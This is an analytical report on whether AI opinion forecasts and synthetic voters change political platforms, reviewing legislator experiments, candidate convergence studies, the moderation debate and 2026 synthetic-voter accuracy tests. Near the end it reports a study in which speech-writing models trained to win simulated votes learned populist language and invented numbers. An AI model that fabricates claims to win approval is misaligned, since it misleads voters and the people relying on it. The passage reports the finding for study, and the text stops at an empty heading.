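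The type of issue probably mattered as well. A legislator who learns that her constituents support a tax rebate can vote for it with little political risk. If she learns that they disagree with her on abortion, she has to weigh that against her convictions and her party. Donors and activists may matter more to her career than the average constituent. Hager and Hilbig suggest that German ministers changed their emphasis on prominent topics and their positions on obscure ones, because a reversal on a prominent topic looks opportunistic. Their data barely support this. Agreement with the public rose by 0.13 points on prominent topics and 0.19 on the others, a difference well within the margin of error.

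Politicians can also accept the information without changing their positions. In an experiment before Indonesia's 2024 election, summarized by PoliSciData, politicians underestimated how much voters worried about the environment. They revised their beliefs when researchers corrected them, but they did not become more willing to support environmental policy. The Niskanen Center reports a similar result from the political scientist Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated their constituents' financial struggles and that correcting the politicians did not change their opinions.

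In other cases, correcting a belief changes an opinion that depended on it. *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices* (2023) describes a survey experiment with 534 state legislators, who vastly overestimated how many of the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices and violence. Learning the truth made the legislators less supportive of undemocratic practices themselves. A legislator who would break the rules only because she expects the other side to do so has a reason to stop when she learns that it won't, whereas a poll gives no such reason to change to someone who opposes abortion on principle.

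Many legislators may represent their districts without knowing much about them, because a legislator who resembles her voters can often vote as they would by following her own views. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. The results generally supported the theory that voters get representation by electing people who share their ideology, and gave little support to the theory that legislators follow voters to get re-elected. Kalla and Porter's survey is consistent with this. Legislators misjudged opinion by about 18 points, yet on issues where at least 55 percent of the district was on one side, they said they would vote with that side about four times in five.

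If voters are represented mainly in this way, a better forecast will change the behaviour of sitting legislators less than the median voter theorem implies. It could still affect which candidates run or which ones a party supports, but none of these experiments tested that.

### What would change with cheaper and faster forecasts

AI can lower the price of a forecast, but price did not deter the 89 percent of legislators who ignored free data. A campaign that buys an AI model is closer to the German cabinet than to those legislators, because it wants the answers. But if it mainly wants help with wording, as Jacobs and Shapiro would expect, a more accurate model may improve its speeches without changing its platform.

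The speed of AI predictions could make more difference. Butler and Nickerson had to survey more than 10,000 people to inform half of one small legislature about one set of proposals, and nobody does that for an ordinary bill. A model that gave a usable estimate for any district within minutes could cover thousands of minor questions that pollsters never ask. If the New Mexico result holds more widely, those are the questions on which politicians are most likely to follow opinion. Many smaller commitments could then move towards the views of local majorities while the big disputes between the parties stayed the same, so voters would notice little of the change.

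More frequent forecasts might also keep a subject in politicians' minds. In the German parliament, a report changed ministers' speeches more when another report on the same topic had appeared within the previous 33 days. The evidence is tentative, and Hager and Hilbig found no such difference in the government's press releases and other publications.

AI forecasts may not be as accurate as the polls in these studies. The politicians studied received results from real people, whereas a forecast may come from a model whose errors nobody has checked in their district. A campaign that trained a model on the letters and calls it received and on attendance at its events could reproduce the bias that Broockman and Skovron found, and would have a precise-looking number to support it.

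Butler and Nickerson, like Kalla and Porter, also informed only sitting legislators and not their rivals. Nobody has randomly given accurate forecasts to both candidates in some races and to neither in others, and then compared their platforms. In the same-sex marriage example, the Democrat would have learned from such forecasts that she was right about her district, and the Republican that she was on the losing side. The Republican might have moved towards the Democrat's position, or kept her own and looked for a better way to describe it.

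## How far candidates converge in US and French elections

Without an experiment on rival candidates, the best available evidence comes from real elections. American and French campaigns have polled voters for decades. If rival candidates differed mainly because they didn't know what voters wanted, their platforms should be close together by now. The evidence covers candidates' platforms and their votes in office, and it comes from campaigns that used ordinary polls rather than AI.

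### Measuring where a candidate stands

Researchers often measure a legislator's position from roll calls, the votes that record each member's choice. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) mainly uses a score from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal organisation. The group picks about 20 prominent votes in each two-year Congress and rates every House member from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more liberal records. Another common score, DW-NOMINATE, uses all roll calls and places legislators on a line so that their positions predict as many votes as possible.

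Only candidates who won have roll-call records, and these show how they voted but not why. Progressive Democrats sometimes vote against their own party's bills because the bills don't go far enough, and standard models count these votes as moderate. According to Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don't Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* (2026), such models rank Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies in the "Squad" between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House. When Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis allowed for protest votes, Squad members took six of the seven most liberal places.

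Questionnaires can also cover candidates who lose. *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) used a 1996 questionnaire in which the nonpartisan group Project Vote Smart asked congressional candidates which policies they would support. But candidates can decline to answer, and those who want to stay vague have the most reason to do so.

Websites and manifestos come closest to platforms, because candidates write them to tell voters what they would do. Di Tella, Kotti and colleagues (2023), in *Keep your Enemies Closer*, scored them by their words. If $p^R_w$ and $p^L_w$ are the average frequencies of word $w$ in texts by right-wing and left-wing candidates, the word's score is

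$$s_w=\frac{p^R_w-p^L_w}{p^R_w+p^L_w}.$$

A word that the right uses three times as often as the left scores 0.5, and one that only the left uses scores −1. A text's score is the average over its words. This method works for thousands of candidates at once, but it can give similar scores to a promise to raise income tax and a promise to cut it, because they contain nearly the same words. It also can't distinguish a candidate who has dropped a policy from one who has merely stopped mentioning it.

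### What winners do in office

Ansolabehere and colleagues studied US House candidates from 1874 to 1996 and found that they mostly took their national party's position and moderated very little to suit their districts. Candidates matched their districts more closely from the 1940s to the 1970s, then less closely in the 1980s and 1990s, even though polling had improved.

Republican and Democratic representatives vote differently even when they represent similar districts. Fowler and Hall estimate in *Constituent Interests and Legislative Representation* that if chance gives a district a Republican instead of a Democrat, its representative will vote differently on about one bill in three. The median voter theorem predicts no difference.

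Fowler and Hall (2016), in *The Elusive Quest for Convergence*, looked at eight policy areas and found that the parties differed just as much in the districts with most at stake as they did elsewhere. They used demographics to identify these districts, such as those with many farm workers for agriculture votes or many military personnel for military votes. The result weakens one possible defence of the theorem, which is that candidates are free to ignore voters on most bills because those bills don't matter to most districts. Demographics are a rough guide to opinion, since farm workers may disagree about a farm bill, but convergence should have been easiest to find in these districts.

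Voters may have some influence even when the parties are far apart, because each party might still be more moderate than it would like to be. Lee and colleagues tested for this weaker influence. They distinguish between voters who *affect* policies, by making candidates change their positions, and voters who merely *elect* policies, by choosing between candidates who won't change them.

Their test uses elections so close that luck decided them. Suppose Democrats narrowly win some districts in 1992 and narrowly lose similar ones. In 1994 they will be stronger in the districts they hold, because incumbents have an advantage. If voters affect policies, this extra strength should let Democratic candidates be more liberal and force Republican candidates to be less conservative. If voters only elect policies, it should change only which party is likely to win.

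Lee and colleagues applied this to 915 House races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52 percent of the vote:

1. In the term after the close election, Democratic winners scored 47.6 points higher than Republican winners on the 100-point liberalism scale.
2. Districts that a Democrat had narrowly won were 48 percentage points more likely to elect a Democrat next time.
3. The change in the winning party should therefore raise a district's score in the following term by 0.48 × 47.6, or about 22.8 points.
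4. The actual difference in that term was 21.2 points.

The change of party accounts for the whole difference, so none of it comes from candidates moving because they had become stronger or weaker. DW-NOMINATE scores gave the same result. Lee and colleagues suggest that candidates can't credibly promise to compromise, as in Alesina's model, so they vote as they like once elected.

There are other explanations for this result. Di Tella and colleagues point out that a narrow win may give a party more votes next time without changing anyone's opinion of its policies, in which case a strategic candidate has no reason to change position. Lee and colleagues mention models in which a weak challenger becomes more extreme because the incumbent already holds the moderate position. If some challengers did this while others moderated, the average effect could be zero even though all of them were responding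 to voters. In 68 percent of cases, the same person held the seat in both terms, and their record would have made changing position awkward. The result is good evidence that gaining or losing electoral strength doesn't change House members' positions much, but weaker evidence that voters' opinions don't.

### Candidates who rewrite their platforms between rounds

Candidates change what they publish during a campaign. Di Tella and colleagues collected about 9,000 primary and general election websites from US House races between 2002 and 2016, and about 57,000 manifestos from French parliamentary and local elections between 1958 and 2022. Before the first round, French candidates write a two-page manifesto that the state mails to every voter. Finalists can write a new one for the runoff a week later. In both countries, the researchers could therefore compare the same candidate's text at two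 stages of one election.

The US comparison covers 1,236 candidates who faced competition in both the primary and the general election. After the primary, the average Democrat and the average Republican moved towards each other, one by 0.33 and the other by 0.42 of a standard deviation of the primary scores. Democrats still used mainly left-wing language and Republicans mainly right-wing language. Among 9,866 candidates in France, every political group moved towards the centre, and the far right moved furthest, by 0.73 of a standard deviation. Candidates in both countries also gave more space to topics they had barely mentioned before.

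Candidates might move inward for reasons unrelated to their opponents, such as party discipline loosening after the first round. To rule this out, Di Tella and colleagues looked at races where luck decided the opponent. In 2022 Franck Riester, a centrist (0.07), came first in the first round in a French constituency. A far-right candidate (0.93) narrowly beat a left-wing candidate (−0.86) for second place. Riester's second-round manifesto scored 0.30. It dropped left-wing terms such as "climate emergency" and "minimum pension" and added right-wing ones such as "defense". If the left-wing candidate had won a few more votes, Riester would have had a reason to move left instead.

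In French races of this kind, the leading candidate's ideology moved closer to the actual opponent's than to the ideology of the candidate who narrowly missed the runoff, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. This is the best evidence from either country that candidates adjust to a particular rival, as the median voter theorem assumes.

Di Tella and colleagues found no such effect on ideology in the United States. The American Economic Association's *Moving toward the center* (2025) concludes that US politicians rarely move towards their opponent's ideology, but the test could hardly have detected such moves. A Republican is normally to the right of both the winner and the runner-up in the Democratic primary, so any step to the left brings her closer to both by the same amount. The test works better for the complexity of candidates' language, because a Republican's language is often more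 complex than one Democrat's and less complex than the other's. On this measure, US candidates did move towards the opponent they faced.

In both countries, candidates adjusted more to opponents who were moderate, were incumbents or came from locally strong parties. Experienced and previously successful candidates adjusted the most, although they had the least need to. If the others adjusted less because they didn't know what voters wanted, a cheap forecast could help them adjust more.

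Candidates may moderate their campaign texts to win and then vote as they prefer, which would fit both this study and the one by Lee and colleagues. But the two studies cover mostly different years, and neither compares a candidate's website with her later votes.

### Why candidates stay apart

An American candidate may have to win her party's primary before the general election. Half of House general elections between 2002 and 2016 followed at least one contested primary. The change in candidates' websites after primaries suggests that primaries keep candidates away from the centre, and Di Tella and colleagues cite Barry Burden's finding that House members voted more moderately after the 1992 primaries than before them. But primaries probably aren't the main cause of the gap between opposing candidates. *Candidate positioning and responsiveness to constituent opinion in the U.S. House* uses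 surveys to measure each district's ideology and presents evidence that primary voters' positions don't explain the gap. Its findings are more consistent with candidates having their own policy aims or needing resources.

Those resources include donors' money and activists' time. Suppose a step towards the centre would win a candidate one point from swing voters but lose her two because donors and volunteers who dislike it would withdraw their help. She would then stay where she is even if she cared only about votes. A candidate may also stay away from the centre to keep her supporters from abstaining, as in Wolf and Meir's model.

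Candidates' convictions also matter, but the Wittman and Calvert result implies that conviction alone should not keep platforms far apart when candidates can predict the vote well. American candidates have many polls, yet their platforms remain far apart. Either elections are still hard to predict, or following their convictions loses candidates too few votes to deter them.

Voters may punish a candidate for changing her position. *Strategic flip-flopping in political competition* (2023) models two candidates who already have platforms when they learn the median voter's exact position, and who face a penalty for changing them. In the model, each candidate's best new platform is a weighted average of her old one and the median voter's position.

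In an example with the same structure, candidate A starts at 2 and candidate B at 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and both learn that the median voter is at 6. The median voter penalizes each candidate by the squared distance between the candidate's new platform and 6, plus the squared distance between the candidate's old and new platforms. Each candidate minimizes this penalty by moving halfway to 6, which takes A to 4 and B to 7.5.

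| What the candidates do | A's penalty | B's penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither moves | 16 | 9 | B |
| Only A moves | 8 | 9 | A |
| Only B moves | 16 | 4.5 | B |
| Both move | 8 | 4.5 | B |

B prefers to stay put if A stays, but has to move if A moves. A gains by moving only if B stays, so each has to be unpredictable. A candidate who changes platform has to explain herself to her party and donors. If that burden offsets a fifth of what office is worth to her, B moves 80 percent of the time and A moves 20 percent of the time. In the most common outcome, A stays at 2 and B goes to 7.5, so the platforms are still 5.5 apart even when both candidates know precisely what the median voter wants.

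### How many votes moderation still wins

The prospect of gaining votes by moving to the centre works against the pressures that keep candidates apart. The size of that gain in the United States was fiercely disputed in 2025 and 2026.

Split Ticket's *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) found that moderates do better. Split Ticket, an election-modeling group, measures "wins above replacement" by comparing each candidate's result with what a typical candidate would have achieved in the same race. In 2018 the Blue Dogs, the most moderate group of House Democrats, did 4.8 points better than expected and 5 points better than the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In 2020, 2022 and 2024, the more moderate group in each party also did better. Split Ticket used group membership to identify moderates because DW-NOMINATE voting scores make Ocasio-Cortez look moderate. With those scores, the relationship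 between moderation and performance disappears for Democrats.

The political scientists Adam Bonica and Jake Grumbach replied in Boston Review (2026) that moderation used to win votes but that the advantage has largely disappeared as elections have become more national and polarized. They estimate that moderation gains a candidate less than half a percentage point of the vote and calculate that it would not have changed the result of any close House race in 2024.

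In the same Boston Review forum, the data journalist G. Elliott Morris gives an estimate between the two. He calculates that a Democrat who moved from the middle of the party in the House to the position of Jared Golden, a moderate from Maine, would gain about 1.4 points in the margin between the candidates, with a plausible range from near zero to about three. That gain has fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2000. Because the margin changes by two points when one percent of voters switch sides, 1.4 points of margin equals about 0.7 points of vote share, which is not far from Bonica and Grumbach's estimate.

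Part of the disagreement is about which factors to hold constant. *The New York Times* also reported an advantage for moderates, but in *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion*, Bonica argues that it disappears after controlling for fundraising and incumbency. These controls are reasonable if moderates merely happen to be well-funded incumbents. But if a moderate platform helped them raise money or win the seat in the first place, the controls also remove part of the effect of moderation. In The Argument, a member of Split Ticket reanalysed the newspaper's data using wins above replacement and still found moderates ahead. Bonica and Grumbach have accused Split Ticket of adjusting its model in favour of moderates. According to *Moderation is good for its own sake*, Split Ticket's Lakshya Jain replies that the adjustments are tiny and don't change the main result.

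Other research gives each side some support. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* describes work by Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Kistner in which the overall benefit of moderation was statistically indistinguishable from zero by 2010–2016. House incumbents still benefited from moderation, but challengers no longer did, probably because voters know less about them. Fowler and Lewis found a larger penalty for extremism after correcting roll-call scores for protest votes.

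The individual scores are also noisy. *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates* (2025) compares them with the baseball statistic that inspired them, which uses more than 100 games a year, while a politician faces a general election at most once every two years. Moderation probably still helps, but it adds at most a point or two to a candidate's margin in a typical race, and it helps more reliably when voters already know the candidate.

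The value of that gain depends on how close the district is. Suppose forecasts of the margin have a typical error of 8 points. An extra 1.4 points would then raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent if she expects a tie, but only from 2.3 to 3.4 percent if she expects to lose by 16 points. Candidates in safe districts therefore have almost no electoral reason to moderate, however well they know their voters.

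### What a better forecast would change

A better forecast would remove simple mistakes about voters, such as the large overestimates of conservative opinion that Broockman and Skovron found. It would also help a candidate choose her first platform, and would be more useful then than after she had committed herself. If she knew before her primary what the general electorate wanted, she could look for positions acceptable to both primary and general election voters and avoid having to change her mind in public.

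Forecasts could help candidates manage primaries, donors and turnout without bringing their platforms closer together. If a campaign knew how many supporters would stay at home after each change of policy, it could find the best compromise between keeping them and winning swing voters, which might be further from the centre than its current platform. A candidate might also move away from the centre if a forecast showed that she would lose only half a point by following her convictions.

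Credibility would remain a problem, because a forecast of what voters want gives them no reason to believe that a candidate will deliver it. Even with a more accurate measure of public opinion, candidates would not know how many votes they would gain by changing their platforms. An AI model that learned this from past elections would have to rely on the same few results that analysts already interpret differently.

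Forecasts can also become outdated before the election. Morris recalls that in early 2025 some strategists advised Democrats to avoid immigration because it was Donald Trump's strongest issue. About a year later, net approval of the US immigration enforcement agency had fallen from +16 to −20. Morris argues that parties should forecast where opinion is going instead of only measuring where it is. A campaign that had fitted its immigration policy to a perfect poll in February 2025 would have needed such a forecast.

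## Synthetic voters in the 2026 US midterm campaigns

Several companies now sell forecasts of how voters would react to events that haven't happened. Their products use *synthetic voters*, AI-generated respondents that a campaign can question in place of real people. Republican campaigns in particular tried them before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Predicting how voters would respond to a new policy would help a campaign choose its platform, but most of the published evidence from 2026 is about messages, ads and reactions to the news.

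### How an AI model answers for a voter

The best-known vendor is Aaru, a New York company that three teenagers founded in March 2024. Albergotti (2024), in *No people, no problem*, described how it forecast elections that year:

1. Aaru uses census data to build a copy of a district's electorate out of AI agents.
2. It gives each agent hundreds of traits, including family relationships and aspirations.
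3. The agents read online news that resembles what the voters they represent would see.
4. A language model answers the client's question as each agent, working through several steps of reasoning first.
5. Aaru adds up the answers.

A typical Aaru poll used about 5,000 agents, took 30 to 90 seconds, and cost less than a tenth as much as a survey of people. Aaru now also collects credit card histories and food-delivery orders, according to *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026).

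Aaru has not disclosed in detail how its system works, but the polling company Verasight has published the instructions for a simpler one. For *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) wrote descriptions of 1,500 real survey respondents. One described a 39-year-old Hispanic man in Florida, a moderate who leaned Republican, had voted in 2024 and somewhat disapproved of Donald Trump's tariffs. They told a language model to adopt each description and choose from the answers the real person had been offered. They could then compare the simulated survey with the real one.

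Campaigns mostly ask these systems what voters think of a candidate or of the president's handling of an issue, or how well an ad would work. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that a British company, Prime Radiant, is building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest topics for canvassers street by street. Key also notes that businesses use synthetic audiences to test ideas they don't want to leak, and a candidate could do the same with an unpopular position.

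### Who used them in 2026

Republicans used at least three AI products to follow public opinion, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. Strategists who had used Aaru, which simulates voters, said it was good at reproducing the electorate of a particular area. MiroFish also simulates people, but a campaign loads in polls and news stories, then asks how an event such as the end of the Iran war would affect voters. EyesOver scans millions of social media sites a day for changes in mood instead of using synthetic voters, and one strategist called it "crazy accurate at predicting trends".

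Democrats moved more slowly, partly because their operatives worried about privacy and about their own jobs. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily at work. The survey covered any use of AI, so it doesn't show how many consultants used synthetic voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns also experimented with AI text conversations to hear from more real voters.

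There is no documented case of a campaign changing a policy position because of synthetic voters. Such cases may have gone unreported, because most of Aaru's clients kept quiet about using it. In 2024 its founders told Albergotti that one California campaign was relying mainly on Aaru for its polling. Key reports the company's boast that its technology is "used to select candidates for office", but gives no example. If this is true, the effect on policy could be large, because Lee and colleagues found that American voters influence policy mainly through their choice of candidate.

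Accounts published since the election add little about platforms. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported that Republican strategists were still learning how to use AI in ads after heavy losses. Those losses are poor evidence about synthetic voters, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote that fundamental questions about the technology's reliability remained open.

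### Predicting an election result

In June 2024 George Latimer beat Jamaal Bowman in a New York congressional primary by 58.7 to 41.3 percent. Albergotti reported that Aaru had predicted the result to within 371 votes. Roytburg reported that Aaru's simulation of a New York mayoral primary also came close, within 2,000 votes of the final count.

These results are unusually accurate and may not be typical. Roughly 80,000 people voted in Latimer's race, and even a perfectly representative sample of 5,000 of them would have a standard error of about 550 votes, so missing by only 371 takes some luck. The company also chooses which forecasts to publicize. A forecaster who is typically wrong by 5 points about the winner's share will land within half a point about once in 12 or 13 attempts. Aaru's agents read the news too, so their forecasts may partly reflect human polls.

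The mayoral claim is even harder to check. Roytburg puts turnout at nearly 2 million, which fits the November 2025 general election better than the June Democratic primary, in which about 1.1 million people voted.

Aaru did worse in the 2024 presidential election. In mid-September it projected that Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, and Trump won it by about 1.5. Just before election day it had Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and she lost all four. Many polls of real people also underestimated Trump, so this shows that synthetic voters can fail in the same way as polls, but not that they are worse.

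A fair test needs forecasts made before the election, because a language model's training data may include the results of past elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test of 14 Senate races. Its researchers created 1,000 AI voters per state from the 2024 election results and recent party identification figures, and questioned them with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They compared these forecasts with polling averages from the same day, five weeks before the election.

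| | Synthetic voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Much of the difference in error comes from the average lean. Without it, the typical error would be about 6 points for the synthetic voters and 5 for the polls. The extra Republican lean may have come from tying the synthetic voters to the 2024 results in a year when voters moved towards the Democrats. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome, and it tested its own system rather than Aaru's. With only 14 races, the gap could be partly chance. Still, the synthetic voters came fairly close to the polls in accuracy on what is probably their easiest task.

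A university team erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave AI voters biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, news to read. The team estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points in the 2026 House elections, when the polling average was 8.7. AI voters with only demographic traits had produced too low an estimate, and the added detail raised it too far.

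### Estimating what particular groups think

To choose a platform, a campaign needs to know what different groups want and how readily they change their votes. In Verasight's Senate test, the AI voters usually got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size. They were least accurate about young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. These groups lack firm party loyalties, and both parties favour such voters in Lindbeck and Weibull's model, so they are the groups a campaign most needs to understand.

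Earlier models had similar trouble. In 2025, Morris found an average error of 8 points across demographic groups in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*. The error on disapproval of Trump was as large as 15 points for Black respondents and 30 for a smaller group, according to FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). The largest errors are less certain because a survey of 1,500 people includes only about 15 from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, so the human figure is unreliable too.

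AI answers tend to cluster around those of an average person. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) explains that training favours common patterns of language, so unusual views become rarer in a model's answers than among people. Models also tend to be agreeable, which produces moderate opinions and false consensus. Claudio Novelli adds in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that outliers matter in politics because they influence other people and can shift opinion.

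Models can also misrepresent minorities. Roytburg cites a Cornell-led study in which thousands of AI respondents gave "flattened" portraits of marginalised groups, closer to how others see them than to how they see themselves. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that when researchers have little real data, simulated opinions can seem plausible but differ greatly from the real group's views.

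*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", AI copies of particular people, and found that they captured individuals only slightly better than personas with no personal details. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Pereira found that Swedish politicians' beliefs about voters already leaned towards the views of the privileged, so synthetic voters may do least to correct politicians' beliefs about less privileged voters, where those beliefs are most mistaken.

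### Predicting the response to a new position

A campaign that wants to optimise its platform has to predict how its vote would change if it adopted a position that nobody has yet taken. Let $V(x)$ be the share of the vote that platform $x$ would really win, and let $e(x)$ be the error in the AI forecast. When a campaign compares $x$ with another platform $y$, the predicted advantage of $x$ is

$$V(x)-V(y)+e(x)-e(y).$$

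If a model overestimates Republican support by 6 points for every platform, the errors cancel when the campaign compares platforms, and it still picks the better one. But if the error changes with the platform, the estimated difference between platforms will be wrong and the campaign could pick the worse one, even if the model predicts the current vote perfectly. The accuracy of an election forecast is therefore weak evidence of whether a product can choose policies.

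A move to the centre probably wins an American candidate at most about one percent of the vote, so the errors would have to cancel almost exactly. Otherwise, a campaign could easily mistake a change in the model's error for a gain of that size.

Results on policy questions are discouraging. Morris and colleagues gave GPT-5 each survey respondent's party, ideology, voting history and opinion of tariffs. Their best estimate of House voting intentions was within 1 point of the real survey, but the estimate of whether people preferred legal status or deportation for most undocumented immigrants was off by 11.3 points. The set-up that was most accurate on the House vote was least accurate on approval of Trump, so a campaign can't assume a model tuned on past elections will work on policy.

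Immigration is at least a familiar issue. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* found models "severely lacking" on new questions. On Trump, by contrast, models can learn from thousands of published poll results. In December 2025 the company invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, which it then asked 2,000 adults. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that synthetic answers failed to match the human ones on both political and non-political topics. These tests used 2025 models. The company has also had GPT-6 answer questions from a large 2026 academic survey. The survey's results, once published, should show whether newer models do better.

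A campaign also needs to know which kinds of voters would respond. Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026) describes a study that used AI answers to estimate relationships between people's characteristics and their opinions. Forty-eight percent of the estimates differed significantly from those based on human answers. Nearly a third of the differing estimates, or roughly 15 percent of the total, had the opposite sign and would have led a campaign to the opposite of the right conclusion. The answers also changed when the researchers reworded their instructions or repeated the exercise after a model update.

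Models are especially unreliable when partisans don't react as expected. A Harvard study that Albergotti quotes found that ChatGPT exaggerated the difference between the parties on events after its training, such as the war in Ukraine. The same problem arises when a candidate breaks with her party, because past opinion on the issue may be a poor guide to her supporters' reaction. Fintan Smith, a British pollster, told Key that if party leaders ran around Westminster in chicken costumes, hitting people, a language model would have no way to predict how voters would react.

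Giving AI voters fresh news doesn't fully solve this. After a gunman shot Trump in 2024, many of Aaru's agents switched their support to him, and many switched back within hours. The agents responded to the news, but only a survey of people could show whether voters did the same. Jonaitis and colleagues found that AI voters with access to news gave the Democrats an even larger lead than those without it, although the difference was uncertain.

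Aaru's best argument is that it trains its system on what people do, because people often do not do what they say they will. In a survey by the accounting firm EY, 82 percent of people said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Aaru's co-founder Ned Koh told Roytburg that the real figure is between 20 and 30 percent, and that Aaru's simulation gave about 40. But data on behaviour only covers choices people have already faced, and nobody has yet voted on a new platform. Koh also concedes that Aaru could not predict individuals such as Trump, which matters because a campaign's best platform depends on what its rival does.

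### If every vendor makes the same mistake

Suppose all vendors' AI voters are too close to an average position $m$. A group that wants policy $t_g$ then appears to want $m+c(t_g-m)$, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. In the model of probabilistic voting, where both candidates choose a weighted average $x^*$ of what the groups want, they will now choose

$$m+c\,(x^*-m).$$

In the childcare example, the average voter wants 3.9, but both candidates choose 5.9 if the group at 10 is three times as responsive as the others. If the AI's predictions halve every group's distance from the average, both choose 4.9. The people at 10 lose half of the influence that their willingness to switch would have given them. If all the groups were equally responsive, the error would have no effect, because both candidates would choose 3.9 either way. It would also barely affect candidates who aim for the median voter,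 since the median would appear to be at 3.95 instead of 4.

Because both candidates make the same mistake, neither loses votes to the other, and they can't detect it from the election result. A candidate who found the right platform by surveying real people would gain little. Under the earlier assumption about how strongly votes respond, she would win 50.2 percent of the vote against a rival whose platform stayed at 4.9. That is enough to win a tied race, but in most districts it wouldn't repay the cost of the survey. The forecaster Nate Silver, whom Key quotes, would still pay for it, because a representative sample of hard-to-reach voters gives a campaign information that its competitors lack.

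A shared partisan lean would do more damage, since it would shift both platforms by its full amount. There is less reason to expect one, because Verasight's AI voters were too Republican, while those of Jonaitis and colleagues were far more Democratic than the polls. The direction of the lean seems to depend on how a vendor builds its voters. Bunching is more likely to affect all vendors, since it appears in tests with quite different methods.

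50+1, a site that averages polls, excludes synthetic polls because their errors aren't independent like those of separate surveys, and because they could build a model's bias into the average. Campaigns can correct the bunching if they use surveys of real people to measure it. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Key that researchers have a well-established way to combine real and synthetic respondents to get more out of existing surveys.

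### When a party may rely on a simulated focus group

Novelli and colleagues propose rules for parties that want to replace focus groups (discussions among six to ten people) with simulations. The most important factor is what the party wants to learn. A party that wants to know how voters make sense of an issue needs a group of real people, even when the stakes are low. Simulated participants drift out of character and suppress minority views, and their text lacks the silences and gestures that a good moderator learns from.

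A party that only wants to compare options it already has may use a simulation. The requirements get stricter as the possible harm from a wrong answer increases.

| Use of the answer | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | AI personas, with or without data about real voters |
| Reversible decisions, such as scheduling or allocating staff | AI voters based on real data, preferably with corrections from real people |
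| Paid advertising, targeting and other decisions where errors spread widely | AI voters with corrections from real people, then live groups or experiments before the party acts |

In an invented example, a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three messages, A, B and C. A does best and C does worst. The party then holds three live focus groups, where people find B more relatable and raise doubts about A that the simulation missed. The party chooses B, uses simulated voters to look for weaknesses in it, and learns that opponents could attack it on cost. It rewrites the message and tests it on another live focus group before buying ads.

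The rules are mainly about messages, but a platform would presumably fall into the strictest category, because it affects the whole campaign and is hard to reverse. Novelli told Karpas that a party should not decide whether to join an alliance on the basis of a simulation. By the same reasoning, a campaign could use AI voters to choose which policies to test on real people, but not which to adopt. Novelli and colleagues warn that cheap simulations could tempt parties to choose policies mainly by predicted popularity, and that factions might keep running simulations until they got the answer they wanted. They recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, with outside audits for major decisions.

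Novelli and colleagues would ban some uses, including simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party. This ban would be hard to enforce because a campaign has a legitimate reason to simulate the whole electorate when choosing a platform, and it could use the same AI voters to design attacks. No one has tested whether parties that follow the proposed rules make better decisions. Novelli and colleagues themselves expect strategists under pressure to choose whichever method is faster, and to get worse at interpreting real conversations as they practice less.

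### Leaders who listen to an artificial public

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who has studied campaign technology since 1996, worries about how politicians' use of synthetic voters could affect real ones. Political leaders help decide which subjects the public thinks about and how it understands them. If they learn what "the public" thinks from AI and repeat it to real voters, she told Karpas, the resulting shared reality "has at its core artificiality".

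She offers no example of this happening, and notes that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly either. But the process could be hard to detect, because it shrinks the forecasting error that started it. Suppose the median voter wants 5, every vendor forecasts 6, and leaders in both parties argue for 6. If voters move a fifth of the remaining distance toward 6 after each election, nearly half of the vendors' error would disappear after three elections without any improvement in their models. A survey of real voters would then seem to show that the models had improved.

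## Language models trained to win simulated votes

A campaign with synthetic voters can also use them to train the model that writes its speeches. The voters choose between two speeches thousands of times, and the campaign adjusts the model to write more like the winners. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran this experiment and found that the trained models won more votes but also used more populist language and more numbers with no basis in the candidate's record. The models wrote speeches for candidates but did not choose their policies, so the experiment is about messages.

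### How the training worked

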